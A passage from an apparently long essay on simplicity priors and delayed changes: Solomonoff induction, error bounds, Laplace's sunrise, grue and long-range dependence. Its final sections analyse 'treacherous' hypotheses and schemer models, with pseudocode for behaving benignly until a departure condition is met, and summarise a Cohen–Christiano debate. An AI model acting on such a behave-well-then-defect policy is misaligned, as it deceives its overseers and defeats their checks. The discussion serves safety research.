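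These results apply in the limit of very long delays, so they add little to the case about delays of decades or centuries. The delta code figures and the size of the constant matter more there.

### The average delay

The average delay, which is the sum of each delay times its weight, is infinite both in delta code and under 2^−K(d). In delta code, the band that starts at 2^20 steps contributes at least 2^20/512 = 2,048 steps to the sum, and the band that starts at 2^30 contributes at least 2,097,152. The contributions keep growing, so the sum is infinite. Under 2^−K(d), each delay d contributes at least a constant times 1/log² d, and these also sum to infinity.

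The average delay far exceeds the median even without delays longer than the age of the universe, which would make the average of little practical use. If one step is one second and delays of more than a century are excluded, the average under the delta code is still roughly 80 days, while the median is one second.

### Stakes that grow with the delay

Such averages matter if the stakes grow with the delay, for instance because a fault does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If the damage is proportional to the delay, the expected damage is infinite for the same reason as the average delay. Under 2^−K(d), the expected damage is still infinite if the damage grows more slowly, provided that it is computable and unbounded. For each n, a short program can search for the first delay at which the damage reaches 2^n. That delay has a weight of at least about 1/(n log² n), so its contribution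 to the expected damage grows without limit as n increases. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a more general result. It considers an agent that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and whose weights stay above some positive computable bound. If the agent's utility function is computable, expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this to an agent that acts repeatedly. Such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility depends only on what it perceives and is computable and unbounded. De Blanc considers several remedies, including a smaller set of hypotheses, and suggests that the simplest may be a bounded utility function. For delayed harms, this means setting a limit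 on how bad the harm can be, however late it comes. The choice of limit still has a large effect on the expected harm, because the tail shrinks so slowly.

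## What can a long uneventful record rule out?

The weights in the last two sections are prior weights, so data could correct them. How much ten uneventful years count against a future change depends on the kind of delay. A recurring lag affects the record repeatedly, so a forecaster can find it quickly, but a one-off change has no effect on the record until it happens.

### Finding a recurring lag

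Suppose a device receives a random bit at every step and outputs the bit it received d steps earlier. The forecaster sees the inputs and outputs and knows that d is one of D candidates. A wrong candidate matches the output half the time, so each step eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and about D/2^m are left after m steps. With a million candidates, about one wrong lag is left after 20 steps, and the chance that any is left after 30 steps is about 1 in 1,000. The forecaster needs about log2 D steps to identify d, and no method could manage with far fewer, because m binary observations have only 2^m possible outcomes.

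The prior matters here because the outputs could always be coin tosses unrelated to the inputs. That hypothesis gives each output a probability of 1/2, while the true lag gives it a probability of 1, so every step doubles the odds in favour of the lag. In delta code, a lag of one million steps has an initial penalty of 28 bits, which it makes up in 28 steps. In unary notation the penalty is a million bits, so the forecaster would need about a million observations to accept the same lag. The prior's small penalty for long delays is therefore an advantage when lags recur.

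The observations have to be informative. If nobody touches the shower tap, the water temperature is the same whatever the lag, so you learn nothing about the lag from a year of measurements. The record must also be longer than the lag, d. If a chemical causes illness 30 years after every exposure, a ten-year study will find no cases, however many people take part. Until the first effects appear, a recurring lag is as hard to detect as a one-off change.

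### Waiting for a one-off change

The hypotheses "ones forever" and "ones until step one million, then zeros" make the same predictions for the first million symbols, so after 999,999 ones, the odds between them are the same as at the start.

A quiet record does eliminate the changes that should already have happened. Let b be the number of extra bits that any change requires for its counter, its comparison and its second rule, and let T(n) be the tail weight of delays longer than n. After n quiet steps, the odds that a change still lies ahead, against no change ever, are

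2^−b × T(n) to 1.

T(n) is 1 before there are any data. If one step is one second, delta code gives a T(n) of 6.0 per cent after a quiet day and 3.7 per cent after ten quiet years. The first day reduces the odds of a future change by a factor of 17, and the rest of the ten years reduces them by a further factor of only 1.6. In total, the ten years provide less than five bits of evidence. With b = 20, the odds start at about 1 in a million and end at about 1 in 28 million, so most of the forecaster's confidence comes from b and was there before the record began. (In gamma code the same ten years would provide 28 bits of evidence, so the choice of language matters here too.)

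The size of b depends on what one is worried about. A particular second rule may take hundreds of bits to describe. Someone who is worried about any change at all has to add up the weights of all possible second rules, and a suitable code can make these total nearly 1. What remains of b is then little more than the counter and the comparison. (A later section looks at harmful changes whose timing an agent chooses.)

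Ten quiet years are more reassuring about the near future. After ten years without a change, the chance of one in the next ten years is only about 5 per cent of the chance of one at some point, and 85 per cent of the remaining weight is on delays of more than 68 years. A forecaster predicting only next week can therefore largely rely on a long quiet record.

When the shortest programs replace delta code, a single date can keep much of the weight. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) defines m(t) as the smallest complexity K(n) of any number n ≥ t, so the simplest date still to come has a weight of 2^−m(t). After ten years, this date is at least as simple as 2^31 seconds (68 years), and it keeps its full weight until it arrives.

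### The chance of a surprise at the next step

Hutter derives a similar result for the Solomonoff prior itself, which covers every program and not just dated changes. After n ones, the probability that the next symbol is a zero is

M(0 | n ones) = 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

The probability of a zero cannot be much smaller, because any program that prints at least n ones can be turned into a longer one that runs it, counts the symbols, and prints a zero after the first n. The longer program needs K(n) extra bits plus some fixed instructions. Since this works for every program that fits the record, M gives a zero a probability of at least about 2^−K(n). The same argument applies to any record, so M always keeps at least this much probability for a break in the pattern.

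The probability cannot be much larger than 2^−K(n) either. No sequence of the form "n ones, then a zero" is the beginning of another, so the weights of these sequences under M add up to at most 1. A computer can approximate these weights from below, so by the coding argument in the previous section each is at most a constant times 2^−K(n). The probability of a zero after n ones is this weight divided by the weight of n ones alone. Because a short program prints ones forever, the weight of n ones never falls below a fixed positive amount, so the division only changes the constant.

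The upper limit is far weaker for complicated records. Hutter's general formula multiplies it by 2^(2Km), where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the record. If that program is 100 bits long, the limit is 2^200 × 2^−K(n). This is more than 1 for any record of practical length, so it excludes nothing. Hutter calls these bounds weak.

Because K(n) is low for round numbers, the probability of a break jumps at what Hutter calls "magic" numbers. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a record of 1,000,000 ones with one of 982,093. Both numbers take 28 bits in delta code, but the first can also be written as 10^6, and the numbers 10 and 6 together take only 13 bits. Saving 15 bits could make a break after exactly 1,000,000 ones up to 2^15 = 32,768 times as probable as one after 982,093, though encoding the instruction to raise ten to a power reduces this ratio. Rathmanner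 and Hutter consider the probability almost negligible in both cases.

Hutter defends the jumps with examples of round numbers that did matter, such as the software problems that people expected on 1 January 2000 and the doubling of cells in an early embryo. He also concedes that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates. The year 2000 example supports him only partly, because many programs stored years as two decimal digits, and anyone who knew this had a better reason to expect trouble than the roundness of the number.

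### Laplace's rule and the sunrise

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a much older answer to the question of what a quiet record shows. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance are equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), so after n successes and no failures, the probability that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2).

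Hutter's sunrise example comes from Laplace. After 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that Laplace immediately added that this figure suited only someone who knew nothing about why the sun rises. Many critics ignored this caveat. One objected that by the same reasoning a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old has an 81/82 chance.

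Under Laplace's rule, the probability of k further successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so after a 5,000-year record the sun has only an even chance of rising every day for the next 5,000 years. The probability that it always rises is zero, however long the record, because Laplace spreads his prior evenly over all chances between 0 and 1 and gives no weight to exactly 1. Hutter examines a repair that gives half of the prior to "always" and spreads the other half as before. The probability of a failure is then 1/(n + 2)² at the next trial and 1/(n + 2) at any future time.

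The table compares these answers with dated changes in delta code, with one step per day and b = 20.

| Chance that the sun fails to rise | Tomorrow | Within 5,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 2 | certain |
| Half of the prior on "always" | 1 in 3.3 trillion | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Dated changes, delta code | 1 in 560 trillion | 1 in 540 million | 1 in 20 million |

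The delta code figures are the most reassuring, but only because of b, whose 20 bits contribute a factor of about a million. The 5,000 years of sunrises contribute a factor of about 20. Another 5,000 years would halve the chance that a failure ever occurs under the repaired version of Laplace's rule, but would reduce it by only 4 per cent with dated changes.

The difference comes from what each model assumes about failure. In Laplace's model, the sun has the same chance of failing every day, so each sunrise is evidence that this chance is small. If the sun instead fails on a fixed date, it is certain to rise every day until then, so earlier sunrises are no evidence against that date. Hutter calls it "more than questionable" to treat sunrises as independent trials. An uneventful record does little to show which model is right, because it looks the same whether failures are very rare or not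 yet due.

### Few errors in total

The best-known guarantees for M concern its total number of errors. Suppose that the true sequence comes from a program, without any randomness. At each step M gives some probability to the wrong symbol, and the sum of these probabilities over all steps, however many, is at most

K ln 2,

where K is the complexity of the whole sequence. If M gives the correct symbol a probability p, then the probability of the wrong one, 1 − p, is at most −ln p. Adding up −ln p over all steps gives −ln M(x) for the whole record x. As M(x) is at least about 2^−K, the total is at most about K ln 2.

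If the rule changes at step d, specifying that date adds about log2 d bits to K and therefore about ln d errors to the bound. A delay of a million steps adds 28 bits in delta code, or 19.4 errors. By the same reasoning, finding a recurring lag among D equally weighted candidates takes at most ln D errors, or 13.8 for a million candidates. For a one-off change, M makes fewer errors than the bound allows. It makes one when the change comes and a few more while it settles on the new rule, and their number does not grow with d.

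Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* extends the guarantee to random processes, where even someone who knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. If that person makes E errors on average, M makes at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is at most about K ln 2. For a process of 70 bits and E = 1,000, that is at most about 360 extra errors. As E grows, the extra errors become a negligible share of the total, because the bound grows only with the square root of E.

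These results are strong for a forecaster who makes many predictions and cares equally about each. But Hutter notes that the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance", even after a long record.

A further bound covers only the errors still to come. Apart from a constant, it is

(K(μ | record) + K(n)) ln 2,

where K(μ | record) is the length of the shortest program for the true process μ when the machine also receives the record so far, and errors are measured by how far M's probabilities are from the true ones. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats the same complicated picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors, but after one picture the future bound allows only a few, because the rest of the sequence is copies. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction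 Errors*, use a new variant of complexity for the first term and replace K(n) with the complexity of the record's "randomness deficiency", a measure of how untypical the record is of the process behind it.

The future bound is much less helpful when a change lies ahead. A quiet record doesn't contain the second rule, and it shows only that the date of the change is later than n, so K(μ | record) still includes most of the bits for both. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge this and connect it with David Hume's view that induction assumes the future will resemble the past. The bound holds without this assumption, but it is small only if the assumption is true.

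A small number of errors is also not very reassuring if one of them is irreversible. Some solid-state drives failed after 32,768 hours. Someone who predicted every hour that such a drive would survive the next one would have been right for more than three years and then wrong once. Their error rate would have been about 0.003 per cent, but that one error would have lost them their data.

Hutter's results about losses assume that the loss from each error is between 0 and 1. If a single error can cause as much loss as a million ordinary ones, the same results only limit the total loss to a figure a million times larger. The results also rely on M learning from its mistakes. After a change, M can predict the new behaviour only once it has appeared in the data, which is too late if the first instance is a disaster.

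### Green and grue

Goodman's colour *grue*, which he introduced in 1955, poses a version of this problem. An emerald is grue if it is green and observed before some future date t, or blue and not observed before t. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first observed after t. If all emeralds are grue, newly observed ones go from green to blue at t without any emerald changing colour.

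Supporters of description-length priors can reply that grue takes extra bits to encode, as does the longer of Neth's two Python programs. In an ordinary programming language, this gives a reason to prefer green to grue for any particular date.

However, the date takes few bits to encode. 1 January 2030 is 10,958 days after the start of 2000, and that number takes 20 bits in delta code. Counting in years takes 9 bits. A sceptic also does not have to choose one date. All future dates together have a weight of 2^−b × T(n) relative to green, so green is more probable mainly because of the fixed b bits, and examining more emeralds adds very little.

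*Law without law* (2017) describes a similar puzzle about yes-or-no tests. One test checks whether the latest bit in an observer's record is a one. A second test gives the same answer until the record reaches some large length N, and the opposite answer afterwards. According to a theorem in the paper, a test that has always returned "yes" will probably continue to. Before N, the theorem seems to apply to both tests, even though they will later disagree. The paper's solution is that the theorem only holds for sufficiently long records. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help an observer who has to bet before N.

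The other objection, from Neth, is that simplicity depends on the language. Suppose some people grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen means blue before t and green afterwards. To them, our green emeralds are grue before t and bleen afterwards, so our hypothesis is the one that needs a date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives this reply with 1 January 2030 as the date. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists grue as an open problem for the same reason. New proposals still appear, such as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025).

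A program can translate between the two languages using only the date t and a fixed set of instructions. By the invariance theorem, the complexity of any hypothesis therefore differs between them by at most K(t) plus a constant. For 1 January 2030, the bound is about 20 bits plus the constant.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* also distinguishes the length of the shortest description of one hypothesis from the number of bits needed to specify an arbitrary hypothesis in a class. Any one hypothesis has a short description in a suitable language, but in every language, most of a million possible dates take about 20 bits or more to specify. So a language can make a change in 2030 simpler to describe than no change, but it cannot do this for most dates. Speakers of a "grue" language with 2030 built in still need extra bits to describe a change in 2031.

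According to the paper, people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That would explain why people who use "grue" predict badly after t, but before t their predictions are exactly as accurate as everyone else's.

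## Can short-range laws produce long delays at no extra cost?

So far, every delayed hypothesis has contained a number that sets the length of the delay, but many familiar delays work without one. In a burning fuse, each piece catches fire when the piece next to it burns. This rule does not include time, but the explosion may come an hour after someone lights the fuse.

A *one-step law* computes the next state of a system from its present state alone. That state can preserve differences made by earlier events. A lit fuse, for example, stays different from an unlit one for as long as the flame keeps moving, even though each step depends only on the one before. A late effect can therefore follow from a single rule, without the date, counter or second rule on which the argument for short delays relied.

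### Where the length of the delay comes from

The description has to include the information that fixes the delay. A fuse of a million pieces takes about as many bits to describe as the number one million, so adding a fuse only to produce a delay saves nothing. A fuse saves bits only if the description has to include it for another reason, as with the counters that overflowed.

Suppose an empty tank holds 500,000 litres and gains one litre of water a minute. It overflows after 347 days. Any adequate description of the tank includes its capacity and inflow, which determine the date of the overflow. The overflow is a condition-triggered change, and a hypothesis without it may be longer because it also has to describe a drain.

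Infections work similarly. Ottino-Loffler, Scott and Strogatz (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*, recount a church dinner in California in 1914 at which 93 people caught typhoid from contaminated spaghetti. Their symptoms began between 3 and 29 days later, most often after 6. In a simple model, the bacteria grow at a constant rate r from an initial number N₀, and symptoms begin when they reach a threshold θ. The incubation period is then

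T = (1/r)(log θ − log N₀).

The other three numbers determine the delay T. Growing from one cell to a billion takes about 30 doublings, which is six days if each doubling takes five hours and eight years if each takes 100 days. Bladder tumours among workers in a dye plant took years to appear. In the paper's own model, a random one-step law, harmful cells compete with healthy ones for space, and incubation periods vary widely even among identical patients.

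A one-step law can also produce a long delay from its rules alone. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved an example in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* using Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, can run for 47,176,870 steps and then stop, and no such machine stops later. Its table of rules has ten entries with 24 possibilities each, so it takes about 46 bits to write out. The number 47,176,870 takes only 34 bits in delta code, but the machine's 46 bits include everything that makes it wait and then stop.

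If an observer sees the whole state at every step, a one-step law always satisfies the definition of short-range dependence, because once the next state is known, the present one gives no further information about the future. But observers rarely see the whole state. A guest at the typhoid dinner who had felt well for five days was still far more likely to fall ill on the sixth than someone who had not eaten the spaghetti. The dinner still helped predict illness because no one could see how many bacteria the guest carried.

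Someone who relies on early results can look for signs of a delayed effect before it happens. A blood test may reveal the bacteria before symptoms appear, and a dipstick shows how full the tank is. If the hypothesis just specifies a date, there is nothing comparable to measure.

### Random waits

A law can also produce long delays by chance. Take a process with two states that switches from one to the other with a probability of 2^−20 at each step. The correlation between its present state and its state t steps later is

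(1 − 2^−19)^t,

because each step multiplies the correlation by one minus twice the chance of switching. It falls to 37 per cent after 2^19 = 524,288 steps, or six days if a step is one second. The average wait for a switch is 2^20 steps, or 12 days.

To specify this law, a program must include the exponent 20, which takes 9 bits in delta code. Every exponent from 16 to 31 takes 9 bits, so an average wait of 68 years takes no more bits to specify than one of 18 hours. For a typical delay of d steps, the exponent is about log2 d, and writing it takes about log log d bits, plus smaller terms.

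The law fits the data less well the longer the record runs without a switch. The chance of seeing no switch in n steps is about e^(−n/2^20), so the hypothesis loses about 1.44 bits of log-likelihood for each average wait (2^20 steps) without one. The table gives this penalty for ten years without a switch under several laws, with one step per second.

| Average wait | Bits for the exponent | Bits for a fixed delay of similar length | Bits lost after ten quiet years |
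|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 steps (12 days) | 9 | 29 | 434 |
| 2^24 steps (194 days) | 9 | 33 | 27 |
| 2^28 steps (8.5 years) | 9 | 37 | 1.7 |
| 2^32 steps (136 years) | 10 | 43 | 0.1 |

A long quiet record therefore eliminates laws with waits much shorter than the record and barely affects the others.

The random law needs more bits when the change happens. A law with an average wait of 2^20 steps gives a change at exactly step one million a probability of about 2^−21.4, which adds about 21.4 bits. With the 9 bits for the exponent, the total is 30.4 bits, slightly more than the 28 that delta code needs to name step one million in advance. The random law therefore only defers the log d bits until the change happens, which is too late to help anyone deciding whether to trust a quiet record.

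Random waits also make a change in the near future about as likely as fixed dates did. The single law with exponent 20 has a weight of 2^−9, or 1/512, which is also the total weight of all the fixed delays in the doubling band that starts at 2^20. If random waits and fixed dates start with the same total weight, the chance of ten quiet years followed by a change within the next ten is 0.18 per cent for random waits and 0.20 per cent for fixed dates. With the random law, however, an individual hypothesis with a long delay need not have a tiny weight.

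Waits of this kind are very irregular. If the average is 12 days, about one wait in 20 lasts more than 36 days. The *linear chain trick* produces more regular waits by putting several memoryless stages in a row. The total time then follows an Erlang distribution, as *Generalizations of the 'Linear Chain Trick'* (2018) explains. With j stages, the standard deviation is 1/√j of the average, so 100 stages bring it down to 10 per cent. *An efficient and flexible generalization of transit compartment models* (2026) notes that modellers need to specify only two numbers, the rate and the number of stages. The number 100 takes 11 bits in delta code.

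More elaborate networks of memoryless stages can approximate any distribution of delays, according to *On Erlang ODE approximations of differential equations with distributed time delays* (2025). But a delay of exactly d steps requires a chain of d stages that each last exactly one step, and specifying the number of stages again takes about log d bits.

### How quickly do processes lose their past?

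Results on mixing give the best mathematical support for short-range dependence. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, consider Markov processes, which are random one-step laws, with finitely many states. If such a process can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle, the mutual information between two moments shrinks exponentially with the time between them. The same holds for hidden Markov models.

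Exponential decay can be slow. The two-state process meets both conditions, yet its correlation takes six days to fall to 37 per cent. In general, the speed depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities, and the information falls as |λ₂|^(2t) after t steps. For the two-state process, λ₂ is 1 − 2^−19, and it is also close to 1 for a process with a *slow variable*, a part of the state that changes only rarely or gradually.

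If the process cannot get from every state to every other, the information can level off above zero. This happens with *absorbing states*, which a process never leaves. For example, a fuse that has burned to ash stays ash. In the infection model, both "no harmful cells left" and "only harmful cells left" are absorbing.

A process can produce long waits even when almost everything in it mixes quickly. For example, a device might toss a fair coin repeatedly and count the heads since the last tail. Each tail resets the count to zero, so earlier counts soon stop mattering. But if the device switches off for good after 20 heads in a row, it will run for 2,097,150 tosses on average. The only number in the stopping condition is 20, and the first million tosses give no sign of when the device will stop.

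### The case for expecting short-range dependence

Defenders of short delays can reply that absorbing states and slow variables are special cases. Their most general argument is that a process with few states cannot carry much information. A hidden Markov model with 2^20 states can pass at most 20 bits from the past to the future. The theorem in *Prediction with a Short Memory* then implies that a predictor using only the last 200 observations can come within 0.1 bits per step of the best possible predictor, on average. But missing a single switch in a million steps would hardly change that average. Learning such a predictor can also take an enormous amount of data, because the amount required grows exponentially with the number of past observations it uses.

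Noise also erases information about the past. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) studies grids of cells that all follow the same rule, updating according to their own state and their neighbours' states. If the rule is reversible and every cell suffers random errors, a group of n cells becomes indistinguishable from pure noise after a number of steps proportional to log n. The proof uses entropy, a measure of disorder. Each round of noise shrinks the gap between the group's entropy and its maximum by a fixed share, and a reversible rule can move disorder around but cannot remove it. With two-valued cells and a 1 per cent chance of an error, the gap shrinks by 2 per cent per step, so less than a thousandth of it remains after 350 steps, apart from a correction for the edges of the group.

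Noise limits some neural networks in the same way. According to *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, Maass and Sontag showed that analog networks with Gaussian-like noise can classify sequences only by their last r symbols, for some fixed r.

Irreversible rules can repair errors, and some preserve information for a very long time. Gács notes in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that every finite noisy grid eventually loses its initial state, but an infinite one can keep a single bit forever. In the corresponding finite grids, the time until the bit is lost seems to grow exponentially with size. If n cells preserve a bit for about 2^n steps, a delay of d steps needs about log d cells, and specifying the number of cells takes about log log d bits.

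The repair rule can be long. Andrei Toom found fairly simple ones for two dimensions, such as having each cell take the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north and east. *Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (2017) reports that the only known example on a line of cells is a sophisticated construction by Gács. His proof runs to more than 150 pages, and he remarks that keeping one bit on a line seems to require all the organisation of a general fault-tolerant computer. A defender of short delays can fairly count the rule's length against a hypothesis that uses it, but the same rule works for longer delays, which need only a larger system.

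Finally, a defender can say that the fast version of a law is usually a little shorter. In the two-state process, a switching probability of 1/2 needs the exponent 1, which takes one bit instead of nine. The simplicity prior makes this fast law 256 times as probable as the one with an average wait of 12 days. But it gives average waits of 12 days and eight years the same probability, because both exponents take nine bits.

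Simplicity also gives no general reason to exclude absorbing states. A program makes a state absorbing by setting the probability of leaving it to zero, which is easier to write than 2^−20. A description-length prior gives substantial weight to a probability of exactly zero, whereas a prior spread smoothly over all probabilities gives it none, just as Laplace's prior gave none to the hypothesis that the sun always rises. Whether real systems have absorbing states, slow variables or enough noise to erase the effects of their past is therefore an empirical question.

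### Measured long-range dependence

Lin and Tegmark measured how much one symbol in a sequence reveals about another at a given distance. They used 5,727 notes by Bach, 177,696,512 base pairs of human chromosome 5, and large samples of English and French text. In all of them, the information fell roughly as a *power law*, meaning in proportion to the distance raised to a fixed negative power, which is much slower than an exponential decline. Poems seem to account for much of the long-range information in the French text, and markup code for much of it in the Wikipedia text.

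Lin and Tegmark also show that a short program can generate such sequences. One such program starts with one symbol and replaces it with two copies, each of which differs from the original with a probability of 1 in 10. It then does the same to every new symbol, and after 20 rounds there are about a million symbols. Two symbols from opposite halves have a common ancestor 20 rounds back, so only 40 copying steps separate them, and their correlation is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. If each symbol were instead a copy of the one before it, with the same error rate, the correlation at a distance of half a million would be less than 1 in 10^48,000.

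Requiring short-range dependence makes the description longer in this case. A table that predicts each symbol from the ones just before it would be much longer than the branching program, because with four symbols and a memory of 1,000 steps it would have about 10^602 entries.

The information shared by pairs of symbols does not, however, determine how much longer blocks share. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, constructed two families of random sequences with the same power law for pairs. The information shared by adjacent blocks grows as a power of block length in one family, but only as its logarithm in the other. They used a large language model to estimate this information in Wikipedia and in books published before 1919, and found power-law growth over thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

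Correlations can also extend further than direct dependence, since a chain of short links can connect distant symbols. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) addressed this by measuring how many bits a model uses to encode the next character as the preceding context grows. If dependence had a finite range, the number of bits would stop falling once the context exceeded that range. For web text it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, while for poems it seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues also consider a hidden variable that stays constant throughout a text, such as its topic, which longer contexts would gradually reveal. They think this could explain the continuing fall only if knowing the variable left very little uncertainty.

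The most extensive test is in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which used four language models to measure how much the encoded length of text drops when the available context doubles. The test used 500 documents from a collection of books and 500 from a collection of scientific papers. This measure comes close to the definition of short-range dependence because it isolates what distant text adds to nearer text. The benefit shrank by only about a fifth with each doubling over a thousandfold range of distances, and never reached zero. Computer code and formal mathematical proofs did not follow a single power law. For code, the benefit of doubling the context stayed roughly constant up to about 1,000 characters, then declined.

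These figures depend on the models' predictions, and Lufkin and colleagues caution that their estimate of shared information may not equal the true value. The studies also cover mostly text, where writers deliberately refer back to earlier passages, so the results do not show how often machines or diseases have long-delayed effects. Distant text improves predictions slightly throughout a document, whereas a fuse has no visible effect until the large one at the end. The measurements are therefore evidence against a general expectation of short-range dependence, but they provide little evidence about how often long quiet periods end in sudden change.

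## How many bits does a treacherous hypothesis add?

The program for a treacherous hypothesis can have the same shape as the program for a one-off change.

```
if the departure condition has held at any step so far:
    print the next symbol by the harmful rule
else:
    print the next symbol by the benign predictor
```

Besides a few fixed instructions, this program contains a predictor, a departure condition and a harmful rule. The benign hypothesis needs only the predictor, so the treacherous one is longer by at most

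Δ = K(condition) + K(harmful rule) + c bits.

This is an upper limit, because a shorter program may reuse the same material for more than one part. Both hypotheses fit a record with no treachery equally well, so the odds on the treacherous one remain at least 2^−Δ to 1.

### The departure condition

If the condition is a date, the delta code uses 25 bits to specify a departure after one day and 37 for one after ten years. If the harmful rule and the fixed instructions take 1,000 bits, the whole addition is 1,025 bits for the early departure and 1,037 for the late one. Allowing for a departure at any time after ten years adds less than five bits for the date, because all such dates together hold 3.7 per cent of the weight.

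The condition can also be a state of the world, such as "once departure would succeed". Checking this requires a model of the world and a way to predict the consequences of actions. A hypothesis that lacks these has to add them, which may take a great many bits. But a hypothesis that describes a planning agent already contains them, so the condition needs only a reference to the planner and a threshold. If the threshold is a 99 per cent chance of success, the number 99 takes 11 bits in delta code.

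The condition for treachery adds the same number of bits whether it is met next week or in 50 years, just as the description of a water tank does not grow with the time the tank takes to fill. A stricter threshold may delay treachery by decades while adding only a few bits.

The date is the largest part of the added length only when the harmful rule is very short. For example, "print the opposite of the benign answer" might take 20 bits, while a date ten years away takes 37. Most of the disagreement about treacherous hypotheses concerns the harmful rule and the predictor.

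### The harmful rule

Writing out harmful behaviour action by action takes 2,000 bits for 1,000 actions with four options each, unless the actions follow a pattern. A goal and a search procedure usually take far fewer bits, since the search can work out the actions when they are needed. If the hypothesis already contains a planner, only the goal adds bits.

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith estimates how much a goal adds to the complexity of a large neural network. He discusses "schemers", models that behave well in training as a means to some other goal. One argument for expecting schemers is that so many goals would motivate this behaviour that the simplest of them may be simpler than the goal the developers intended. In Evan Hubinger's toy version, a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its picture of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and only the goal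 differs between schemers and other models.

Carlsmith first bounds the number of parameters needed to represent a concept. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 per cent of them to at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to pass for honest, so it can't save those parameters by leaving the concept out. Models can still differ in how many bits they use to point to one known concept as the goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, an efficient scheme needs at most 50 bits on average to single one out. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the shortest possible pointer to its goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network, over a model whose pointer is of average length.

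Carlsmith thinks this saving is very small, and adds that a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to defect. He also doubts that training selects so strongly for simple goals. If it did, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up pursuing something like "maximize hydrogen", provided that was the simplest long-term goal available.

Under a strict description-length prior, however, the number of bits saved matters, not the fraction of the network they represent. Saving 50 bits multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 2^50, or about 10^15, whether the full description is a thousand bits long or a trillion. Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring if training responds to savings relative to the size of the network, but not if a predictor applies the prior exactly.

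### Is the honest predictor shorter?

The formula for Δ assumes that the treacherous program contains the benign predictor and adds to it. Michael Cohen, who helped design the agent in the sealed room, and fellow AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about this assumption in an online discussion of Cohen's work on imitation.

Cohen argued that a treacherous model has to compute the truth to behave well, and must also work out when and how to depart from it. The part that computes the truth is itself a program, and it should be simpler than the whole. His best guess was therefore that the honest model takes fewer bits than the treacherous one.

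Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that contains it. Suppose the correct predictor is a detailed simulation of a human being. A human has many regularities, so a short program could generate the simulation and then run it. The simulation is a subroutine of this program, but writing it out directly would take more bits than the program does.

Cohen's side has a natural answer. If a short program generates the correct predictor on its way to treachery, another program can do the same work, stop there and print the honest prediction. This gives the bound

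K(honest) ≤ K(treacherous) + (bits to extract the honest prediction) + c.

Extracting the honest prediction takes few bits if the treacherous program stores it under a name before deciding whether to print it. It may take many if the prediction appears only somewhere in the reasoning of an agent that itself appears only somewhere in a long simulation. Christiano anticipated the answer and thought the whole difficulty lay in this step. He pointed out that if the extraction always worked, nobody would need further safeguards, because one could use the shortest model. Cohen said he expected this to be true and studied safeguards in case it was not.

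Christiano's earlier writing gives one reason why the treacherous program might be shorter. A program that simulates a universe must also specify which record inside it to print. If there are 2^300 candidates, this takes about 300 bits. Suppose a different simple universe contains agents who want to influence forecasters and reproduce only records on which important decisions depend. If one candidate in 2^100 qualifies, the program containing these agents needs about 100 fewer bits to specify the record. It is shorter overall only if describing the agents' universe and locating their output adds fewer bits than this saves. Christiano thought it clear that such programs are favored in the limit. Cohen was not convinced, since they might have overheads of their own.

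They also disagreed about how large a gap would be surprising. Christiano wrote that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That is a difference of one part in ten billion, and he thought a much closer match would itself need explaining. Cohen had been thinking of the difference as random noise in the number of bits, which could favour either model.

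Neither of them calculated the gap. Cohen's argument is strong for programs built like the pseudocode above, where deleting the condition and the harmful rule leaves a working honest predictor. It is much weaker for programs in which the honest prediction is a by-product of something else. Cohen has proposed a prior that also penalises memory use, which might make such programs less probable. The next section covers it.

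### Asking a human when the hypotheses disagree

The dispute arose from a method that does not require the honest hypothesis to be the most probable. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator and asks the demonstrator to take over when it is unsure. It works as follows:

1. The imitator gives each hypothesis about the demonstrator a prior weight and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act.
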